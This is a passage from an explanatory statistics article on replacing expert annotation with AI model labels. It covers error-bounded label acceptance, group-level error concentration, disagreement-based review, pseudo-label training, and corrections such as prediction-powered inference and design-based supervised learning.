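She can't calculate this without reference labels, so experts label 1,000 photographs drawn at random. For each uncertainty level, she counts the wrong labels at or below it and adds a margin. With a sample of $m$ photographs, a simple upper bound at 95% confidence is the estimate plus $1.645\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the zeros and ones she has averaged. The results might look like this:

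| Keep labels with confidence of at least | Share of archive kept | Wrong labels among the 1,000 | Estimated total error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 10 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 60% | 22 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 38 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 80% | 60 | 6.0% | 7.2% |

She can keep labels down to 80% confidence, but at 70% the bound exceeds her tolerance. Experts then label the photographs below 80%, about 2,700 of the 9,000 outside the sample. Including the sample, they label 3,700 photographs instead of 10,000. (The real procedure checks every uncertainty level in the archive instead of four.)

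The guarantee relies on $L(u)$ never falling as $u$ rises, since keeping more model labels never removes an error. Let $u^*$ be the lowest level at which the true total error exceeds 5%. The final labels can exceed the 5% tolerance only if the procedure keeps model labels at $u^*$ or beyond. This requires the bound at $u^*$ to be 5% or less, and therefore below the true error, which happens at most 5% of the time with a valid 95% bound. Since only this one bound has to hold, the biologist does not need to correct for checking thousands of levels.

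This argument doesn't require the model to be well calibrated. If its confidence scores are useless, experts have to label more of the archive. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, they could then keep at most about a quarter of its labels, because a fifth of those would be wrong, which is 5% of the archive. The argument does assume that the experts' labels are correct, so errors in them weaken the guarantee.

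Candès and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times with a tolerance of 5%. The savings are the average share of items that experts didn't have to label:

| Task | Model | Error with model labels alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 60% |
| Stance on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18% |
| Political leaning of articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 14% |

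Accuracy alone doesn't explain the savings. GPT-4o had its lowest error rate on misinformation but saved fewer labels there than on global warming, probably because its confidence scores didn't separate right labels from wrong ones as well. ResNet-152 was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, so its 60% saving doesn't show what a zero-shot model would save.

Keeping every model label above a fixed threshold of 90% confidence gave a total error of 10.1% for the headlines and 7.1% for misinformation, both over the tolerance. For political leaning, the fixed threshold met the tolerance and reduced the number of expert labels needed by 18%, more than the new method did. Without reference labels, a user couldn't have known whether the threshold would meet the tolerance.

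Adding a second model can further reduce the number of expert labels needed. For political leaning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone reduced it by 8%. Candès and colleagues reduced it by 42% by training a small program to choose between Claude's label and GPT-4o's for each article and to recalculate the uncertainty. Training that program requires some labelled articles of its own.

### Errors can still fall on one group

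The guarantee covers the whole dataset, including the items experts label. If model labels remain on only 14% of the articles and the tolerance is 5% of all articles, more than a third of those model labels could be wrong without violating the guarantee. Anyone who plans to use the model-labelled items separately needs a stricter rule. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes one that limits the error rate among the answers the AI releases, based on expert checks of the answers each candidate rule would release.

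The errors can also be concentrated in one group of people or one place. A 5% tolerance allows the agency 5,000 wrong labels among its 100,000 photographs. If 10,000 of the photographs come from a mountain district and all 5,000 errors are there, half of that district's labels are wrong even though the guarantee still holds.

Candès and colleagues add a correction for groups, mainly to save money. If a model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in another, experts waste time checking correct labels in the second. The correction divides a small labelled sample by group and uncertainty level. In each resulting subset, it compares the actual error rate with the average stated uncertainty and shifts the scores by the difference, repeating this until the differences are small. It then applies the same shifts to the rest of the dataset. For the news articles, they used five groups of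 outlets with similar political leanings and three levels of uncertainty, and the savings rose from 13.7% to 16.7%.

This correction would also help region B. For its labels with an average confidence of 92%, that average would drop to about 56%, and most of those labels would go to experts. But the guarantee would still cover only the total error.

To limit errors in each region, the agency has to run the procedure separately for each one, with a separate sample, bound and threshold. If the failure probability is 5% per region, the chance that at least one of two regions exceeds its tolerance could be almost 10%. Lowering the failure probability to 2.5% per region keeps that chance to at most 5%.

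The number of photographs to check rises quickly with the number of groups. Each group needs about 60 checked photographs to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, even if the check finds no errors. The simple bound in the example is also unsafe for small samples because it shows no uncertainty when a sample contains no errors, as with the Wald interval. Candès and colleagues used a more careful bound for their main image and text experiments, and that bound is also a safer choice for small groups.

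Grouping photographs by the model's label could hide badgers mislabelled as foxes, because these badgers may be a small share of the many photographs labelled "fox". *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), a paper on labelling cell types, instead tracks errors within each true class, because some rare cell types are clinically important.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

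Another common way to divide the work is to keep a label when two models agree and send the other items to people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, tried this with an original CLIP model and the multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Images on which the models agree | Agreed labels that are right | All labels right after review |
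|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 64.4 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Food-101 | 49.3 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
| Textures (DTD) | 48.0 | 81.3 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 44.0 | 93.0 | 96.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 35.9 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 26.4 | 81.8 | 95.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that agreement strongly indicates a correct label. That is fair for most of these datasets, but for textures, 9% of the final labels would still be wrong after people labeled 52% of the images. Both models chose the same wrong label in each of those cases, so no reviewer would see the errors. The last column is also accurate only if people label every disputed image correctly.

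Human review can also waste effort. On Food-101, CLIP alone was right 89.8% of the time and Qwen only 48.9%. The figures in the table imply that CLIP had already been right on about 83% of the images sent to human reviewers.

Probably approximately correct labelling can also use disagreement between models, because it works with any uncertainty score. The biologist could give higher scores to photographs on which two models disagree. Her random sample would still include photographs on which they agree, so the bound would account for mistakes the models share. *JABER* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking a label when people and AI share a lasting bias. Its method chooses each label's next quality check according to the expected loss.

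### Training another model on the labels

Some users want the labels to train a smaller model, perhaps one that can run inside a wildlife camera. The new model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labeled each of 9,000 plots of artificial signals as one of ten shapes and got 81.7% right. A model trained on those labels was right on 93.1% of new signals, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o. When trained on correct labels instead, the model reached 99.9%.

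Suppose, for example, that 80% of a group of similar photographs are labelled "badger" and the rest have various wrong labels. A new model trained on them learns to call them all badgers, because the correct labels push it in the same direction while the wrong ones largely cancel out. But if 60% of the night-time badgers are labelled "fox", the model may learn to call nearly all of them foxes, making it less accurate on those photographs than the labels it learned from.

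In the signal experiment, Fujimura and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct labels with random wrong ones, and the trained model was still 99.5% accurate. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels, which contained about as many errors, was only 93.1% accurate, so most of its errors probably came from patterns in GPT-4o's mistakes. For example, GPT-4o labelled one recognisable kind of cubic curve as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), and the new model learned the same mistake. It mostly avoided GPT-4o's more scattered errors on other cubic curves. Random errors also do damage if there are enough of them. When 40% of the labels were correct, average accuracy was 47%.

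Training can also lower accuracy. The second network that Wang and colleagues trained on CLIP's confident labels did worse than CLIP until they corrected for the imbalanced class predictions. Chung and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Noisy Zero-shot Pseudolabels*, describe mixed results from earlier attempts to combine a few reference labels with many zero-shot labels. Their method trains the new model to predict both the class and the zero-shot label, using the same internal features for both outputs. The zero-shot labels can therefore help shape these features without serving as the correct answers for the class output. This reduced error by up to 56% compared with standard methods that also learn from unlabelled items.

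A user has to test the new model on reference labels. If the test labels came from the model that labeled the training data, mistakes the new model inherited would be scored as correct. The test also needs enough items from each group to show whether the new model has made a systematic error worse.

### Labels for object detection

Labelling images for object detection by hand is slow because a person must draw a box around each object and name its class. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used three zero-shot detectors to label four datasets, then trained smaller detectors on those labels. All four authors work at Voxel51, which makes the image-dataset software FiftyOne, so they may have a commercial interest in automatic labelling.

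The table gives mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the smallest detector trained. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with a human-drawn box is more than half the area the two boxes cover together. The last column uses the best labelling model at a confidence threshold of 0.2.

| Dataset | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
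| VOC (web photographs, 20 classes) | 0.756 | 0.715 |
| COCO (common objects, 80 classes) | 0.496 | 0.460 |
| LVIS (1,203 classes) | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| BDD (driving scenes, 10 classes) | 0.434 | 0.280 |

Griffin and colleagues call the model labels competitive with human ones on VOC and COCO, where a detector trained on model labels reached 93–95% of the score of one trained on human labels. On driving scenes, it reached only 65%. They estimate that labelling all four datasets would cost about $124,000 through an annotation service and $1.18 in computer time, but the second figure excludes the cost of having people check the labels.

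Moderate confidence thresholds produced the best detectors. Across eleven combinations of labelling model and dataset, a threshold of 0.2 gave the best trained detector in nine and 0.5 in the other two. A threshold of 0.8 always gave the most precise labels but the worst detector. On VOC, 94% of YOLO-World's boxes were correct at 0.8, but they covered only 56% of the objects. At 0.2, about 60% were correct and they covered 89%. Missing boxes harm training because the detector learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. In whole-image classification, dropping an uncertain label only removes a training example, so the best threshold may be different.

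Labels that are good for training can be bad for counting. At a confidence threshold of 0.2, YOLO-World drew 60,026 boxes on the VOC training pictures, about 50% more than the 40,058 that people drew. At 0.5 it drew 40,028, nearly matching the human total, but 21% of those boxes were wrong.

Some classes can fail completely without this being visible in the averages. On the driving scenes, detectors trained on human labels scored 0.313 for "rider" and 0.320 for "motor", while those trained on YOLO-World's labels scored zero for both at all three thresholds. Griffin and colleagues suggest that more descriptive class names could help. Rarity alone doesn't explain these failures, since some of the less common classes in VOC and COCO, such as buses and bears, did as well with model labels as with human ones.

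In a follow-up, *The Label Imitation Game* (2026), Griffin and Corso of Voxel51 point out that confident false labels pass any threshold. They trained a network to compare each labelled object with ten examples of its class and reject those that don't fit. The examples come from the labelling model's most confident labels, so no person has to supply them. The average F1 score for the worst class in each combination of labelling model and dataset rose 28%, from 0.133 to 0.170, which still leaves most of those labels unreliable.

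The method also depends on the most confident labels being mostly right. If a model confidently labels foxes as badgers, the badger examples will include foxes, and the network may accept more foxes with that label. On the driving scenes, where the original labels were weakest compared with human ones, removing the rejected labels didn't improve the trained detectors (0.252 against 0.253). The score rose to 0.269 only after Griffin and Corso trained the network further with up to 100 human labels per class.

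## Correcting counts and comparisons based on model labels

A user who needs only totals can correct them without fixing the individual labels. In the stove example, the development agency's model labeled 39% of the photographs from region A and 27% of those from region B as showing a stove, although the true share was 40% in both. If those percentages held across all 50,000 photographs from each region, the usual formula would give the false 12-point gap a margin of error of only 0.6 points, because it accounts for the number of photographs but not for wrong labels.

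### Using each region's own error rates

The oldest correction works backwards from sensitivity and specificity. If a share θ of the photographs really show a stove, the model finds sensitivity × θ of them and adds (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) in false alarms. Setting the sum equal to the reported share $p$ and solving for θ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

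The corrected rate is (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 for region A and (0.27 − 0.05)/0.55 for region B. Both equal 40%, so there is no gap between the regions after correction.

This correction works only with separate error rates for each region. The model's sensitivity across both regions combined is 75%, which makes the denominator 0.70 and the corrected results 49% and 31%. The false gap grows from 12 points to 17 because the formula divides any gap by 0.70. That division would be right if the model's error rates were the same in both regions, since equal error rates only shrink a real gap, but here unequal error rates created the gap.

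Yue and Vance (2026) found the same failure in real data. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, they compared crowd workers' labels with those of Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million comments from news sites, to see whether comments become more toxic deeper in a reply thread. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Haiku tends to mistake the word "you" for an attack. Among comments that the crowd labeled non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies contain "you" more often, so false alarms become more common with depth.

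Correcting with Haiku's overall error rates means dividing the trend by about 0.46, which raises it to 2.02 points per level. High agreement with people offers little protection either. Yue and Vance calculate that a model with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many comments as the crowd, could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Checking the model separately at each depth would reveal the problem, as checking each region does for the stoves. (The crowd workers saw each comment without the one it answered, but a second group who did see it found no rise with depth either.)

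The formula can also give a negative share, for example if the model labels only 3% of a district's photographs as showing stoves and its false-alarm rate is 5%. The division magnifies chance errors too, especially when the model is poor.

### Adding back the average error

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the model's average over the many unchecked items and add the average difference between reference label and model label in the checked sample:

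$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model label and $Y$ is the reference label. Each is 1 if the photograph shows a stove and 0 if it doesn't. In region B, people found stoves in 40% of the 500 checked photographs, while the model labeled 27% of them as showing stoves. The correction is therefore 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13, and the estimate is 0.27 + 0.13 = 0.40.

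This estimate matches the 40% that people found in the sample, but the correction helps when the sample is slightly unrepresentative. Suppose people had found stoves in 38% of the 500 and the model in 25%, a difference of 13 points. The model's 27% over the rest of the region suggests that the sample contains too few stoves. The corrected estimate is again 0.27 + 0.13 = 40%, while human labels alone would give 38%.

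The standard error, which measures the typical chance error of an estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where each σ² is a variance. With $N$ = 49,500, the second term hardly matters. The first depends on how much the model's errors vary from one photograph to the next. In region B, 95 of the 500 labels are wrong (80 missed stoves and 15 false alarms), which gives a variance of 0.19 − 0.13² ≈ 0.173 and a standard error of about 0.019. In region A, with 35 wrong labels, it is about 0.012. Human labels alone give √(0.24/500) ≈ 0.022 in both regions.

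| Method | Region A (standard error) | Region B (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 39% (0.2 points) | 27% (0.2) |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 40% (1.4) | 40% (2.9) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% (1.2) | 40% (1.9) |
| Human labels alone | 40% (2.2) | 40% (2.2) |

Without the model, people would have to label about 1,660 photographs instead of 500 to match the 1.2 points in region A. In region B, where the model is worse, they would need only about 690. Correcting by sensitivity and specificity in B is less precise than ignoring the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples, if the checked items are a random sample of the whole.

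The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it assumes that the checked and unchecked photographs come from the same population, and that the agency chose the model and prompt without using these reference labels. If the agency picked the prompt that did best on them, the correction would tend to be too small. The reference labels also have to be right, since the method treats every difference from them as the model's mistake.

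When the archive changes, the older formula can be the better choice. Suppose stove ownership in region B rises to 60% next year and the agency collects no new reference labels. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model will label 38% of the new photographs as containing stoves (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). The older formula then gives (0.38 − 0.05)/0.55 = 60%, which is correct, while adding last year's 13 points gives only 51%. But if the new stoves are mostly metal ones that the model detects easily, its sensitivity will have changed too, and the agency would need new reference labels to find this out.

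### Correcting a regression

The agency may also want to know how stove ownership varies with income and household size at the same time, which takes a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for this in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It gives every item a corrected value,

$$\tilde Y_i=g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is a prediction of the reference label, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the item had of being selected for labelling.

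In the simplest version, $g_i$ is the model label. Each photograph in region B had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so a missed stove in the sample gets the value 0 + 100 × (1 − 0) = 100, and a false alarm gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. All other photographs keep their model label. The values 100 and −99 make no sense for a single photograph, but the values add up correctly across photographs. The model labels in region B sum to 13,500, the 80 missed stoves in the sample add 8,000, and the 15 false alarms subtract 1,500. The total is 20,000, or 40% of the 50,000 photographs.

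The agency then runs its regression on the corrected values instead of the labels. If the model misses more stoves in poor homes, the values of 100 will appear more often there and cancel the bias. In the full method, $g_i$ comes from a second, smaller model, trained on reference labels to predict the right answer from the model label and whatever else is known about the item. The method splits the sample so that this smaller model never corrects an item it was trained on. The only firm requirement, as for any weighted sample, is that every item's chance of selection is known and above zero.

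Without a correction, a regression can give badly wrong results even when the labels are good. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with 90% accurate labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In an early example with real data, *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao used ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models to label interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics, so some estimated effects differed greatly from those based on expert labels.

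Not every published correction reliably controls false positives. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that prediction-powered inference kept false positives at the intended rate, while an earlier method from 2020 did so only under very strong assumptions, such as that the model already captures the true relationship perfectly.

### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

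In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 language models to produce 13 million labels for 37 text-labelling tasks from the social sciences. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on human labels and one on each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if it differed from the human-label conclusion on whether there was a significant difference, or on the direction of that difference.

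Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Labels from GPT-4o, the best model overall, showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the conclusions were right. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

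Part of the 31% comes from the 5% significance threshold. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive, although the two results are nearly the same. A second team of human annotators would also flip some borderline results. But borderline cases can't explain all the wrong conclusions, which remained common far from the threshold. The study also left out texts that annotators disagreed on, which probably made the task easier for the models. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, though the toxicity study shows that a model from 2026 can still reverse a trend.

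The type of prompt hardly mattered. The researchers could explain only 15% of the total variation, and the prompt's level of detail and use of examples accounted for far less than 1% of that 15%. Yet by choosing among all the models and prompts, they could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. They could also hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3%.

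Both findings can be true, because the first is about averages and the second is about the most convenient result. Suppose five prompts each give a false positive for 26% of the hypotheses without a real difference, and their errors are independent. The risk of error is then the same whichever prompt a researcher uses, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation. But a researcher who tries all five will find at least one false positive for 78% of those hypotheses (1 − 0.74⁵). Real prompts and models share many errors, which makes each extra attempt less likely to add a false positive, but there are also more than five to try. The 94.4% figure includes some very weak models, which a reviewer might question, but it was still 69.7% with only the seven best models.

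Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend not only settling on models and prompts in advance but also reporting every combination tested.

### What the corrections cost

The same study tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong. Simply replacing some model labels with human ones left a false-positive rate of 30–38%. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered this to the intended 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it a lot. With these corrections, though, the share of real differences that the analysis missed or reversed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

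Much of that loss is only apparent. The agency's uncorrected estimate had a margin of 0.6 points, so it would easily have shown a real gap of 3 points to be significant, but it also showed a significant gap where none exists. After prediction-powered correction, the estimated gap is zero, with a margin of 4.4 points. The agency would now usually miss a real gap of 3 points, but it never had enough reference labels to detect one reliably.

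With 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, a lower rate on average than with any method that used model labels. This is a more serious problem for the corrections, because prediction-powered methods are supposed to give smaller errors than the same human labels would without the model.

The promise depends on conditions that real projects often don't meet. With the simple version, a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% would raise the agency's standard error from 2.2 points to 2.4. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the model labels by a weight that is near zero for a useless model. In theory, it never does worse than human labels alone in large samples, but the user has to estimate the weight from the same few human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned version beats human labels only if the correlation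 between model and reference labels exceeds a level that depends on the number of reference labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the tuned version helped only marginally when a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

The saving also depends on the size of the archive, because it is multiplied by $N/(n+N)$, where $n$ is the number of texts that people have labelled and $N$ is the number they haven't. This factor is close to 1 for the agency. Several of the datasets that Baumann and colleagues used had only about 2,000 texts, so having people label 1,000 of them halved the possible saving.

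Wang and Li (2026) reported more favourable results from a newer test in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each class, instead of a single label, for texts in three datasets. They then combined these probabilities with a few hundred human labels using design-based supervised learning. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the errors in the regression coefficients were smaller than with human labels alone, by about 8% to 21%. A study without a model would need roughly 20% to 60% more human labels to match that.

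The simple correction with ordinary labels did worse than human labels alone for all three models on the hate speech and protest datasets. Using the models' probabilities instead reduced the correction's error by 3% to 21%. Storing the probabilities takes few resources, so a user who plans to correct the results should ask for them. Without human labels to correct them, the probabilities were not reliably better than ordinary labels, beating them in only five of the nine combinations.

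The two studies measured different things, since reducing the error in a coefficient doesn't always change whether it is significant. Together, they suggest that a correction is worth using when the model is good and the archive is much larger than the labelled sample. With a small archive or a weak model, it may be better to label more of the archive by hand and not use the model.

### Planning the number of reference labels

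A user can estimate the benefit in advance. In their paper on power analysis, Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the tuned version. If the correlation between model and reference labels is ρ, the number of reference labels needed falls by about ρ² × 100%. For yes-or-no labels, ρ² follows from the true share θ, the share $p$ that the model reports, and the model's sensitivity:

$$\rho^2=\frac{\theta\,(\text{sensitivity}-p)^2}{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)}$$

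For the stoves, ρ² is 0.73 in region A and 0.37 in region B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in stove ownership between the regions, the agency would need about 1,500 human labels per region without the model and about 680 with it.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large saving. The solar lamps in the earlier example appeared in only about 2.6% of the photographs. The model was right 98.6% of the time but missed 38% of the lamps, so ρ² was about 0.49. Using the model to count lamps would save about half of the labels, while the stove model, which was 93% accurate in region A, would save almost three quarters.

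If the agency photographs the same homes in two different years, the correlation that matters is between the true change in each home and the change in its model labels. A model that misses the same clay stove both times still gets the change right. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this idea to comparisons of translation systems, ranking automatic scores by the squared correlation between differences in those scores and in human ratings. A value of 0.4 means that a comparison needs about 40% fewer human ratings. On the paper's six datasets, comparing systems on the same sentences was generally more efficient than comparing them on different ones.

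These plans require rough estimates of the error rates, which a pilot can provide. If the pilot is small, it is safer to plan with a ρ² at the low end of the range consistent with the pilot data.

### Corrections without reference labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method for users who have no reference labels. The method uses three or more imperfect labellers, such as different language models, instead of human labellers.

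This can work with three models because their answers provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the true share of stoves, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the models' errors are independent and the models do better than chance, the seven shares determine the seven unknowns. Two models provide only three independent shares for five unknowns, so the method needs at least three models.

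The method's main weakness is its assumption that the models make errors independently. Suppose 40% of homes in region B have a stove, and 40% of those stoves are clay ones that all three models miss every time. The models then give the same answers they would give if only 24% of the homes had a stove, so the method would report 24%, however many photographs it had. Different models share many errors, as the tests of language models on multiple-choice questions showed.

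Egami and Shin relax the assumption by letting errors be related, as long as observed features of the item, such as a numerical summary of a text's content, account for the connection. For instance, the method can allow for all the models doing worse on long texts. It still can't recover a stove that every model misses. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families with varied prompts. A fourth model makes a partial check possible because it supplies 15 numbers for nine unknowns. If no set of error rates fits all 15, the assumption is wrong. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption right, since models that all miss the clay stoves would pass this check too.

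Their paper also describes another approach from 2026, which allows any relationship between the models' errors but gives only a range for the true share. To get that range, the user has to supply outside information about the models' accuracy, most directly from a set of reference labels.
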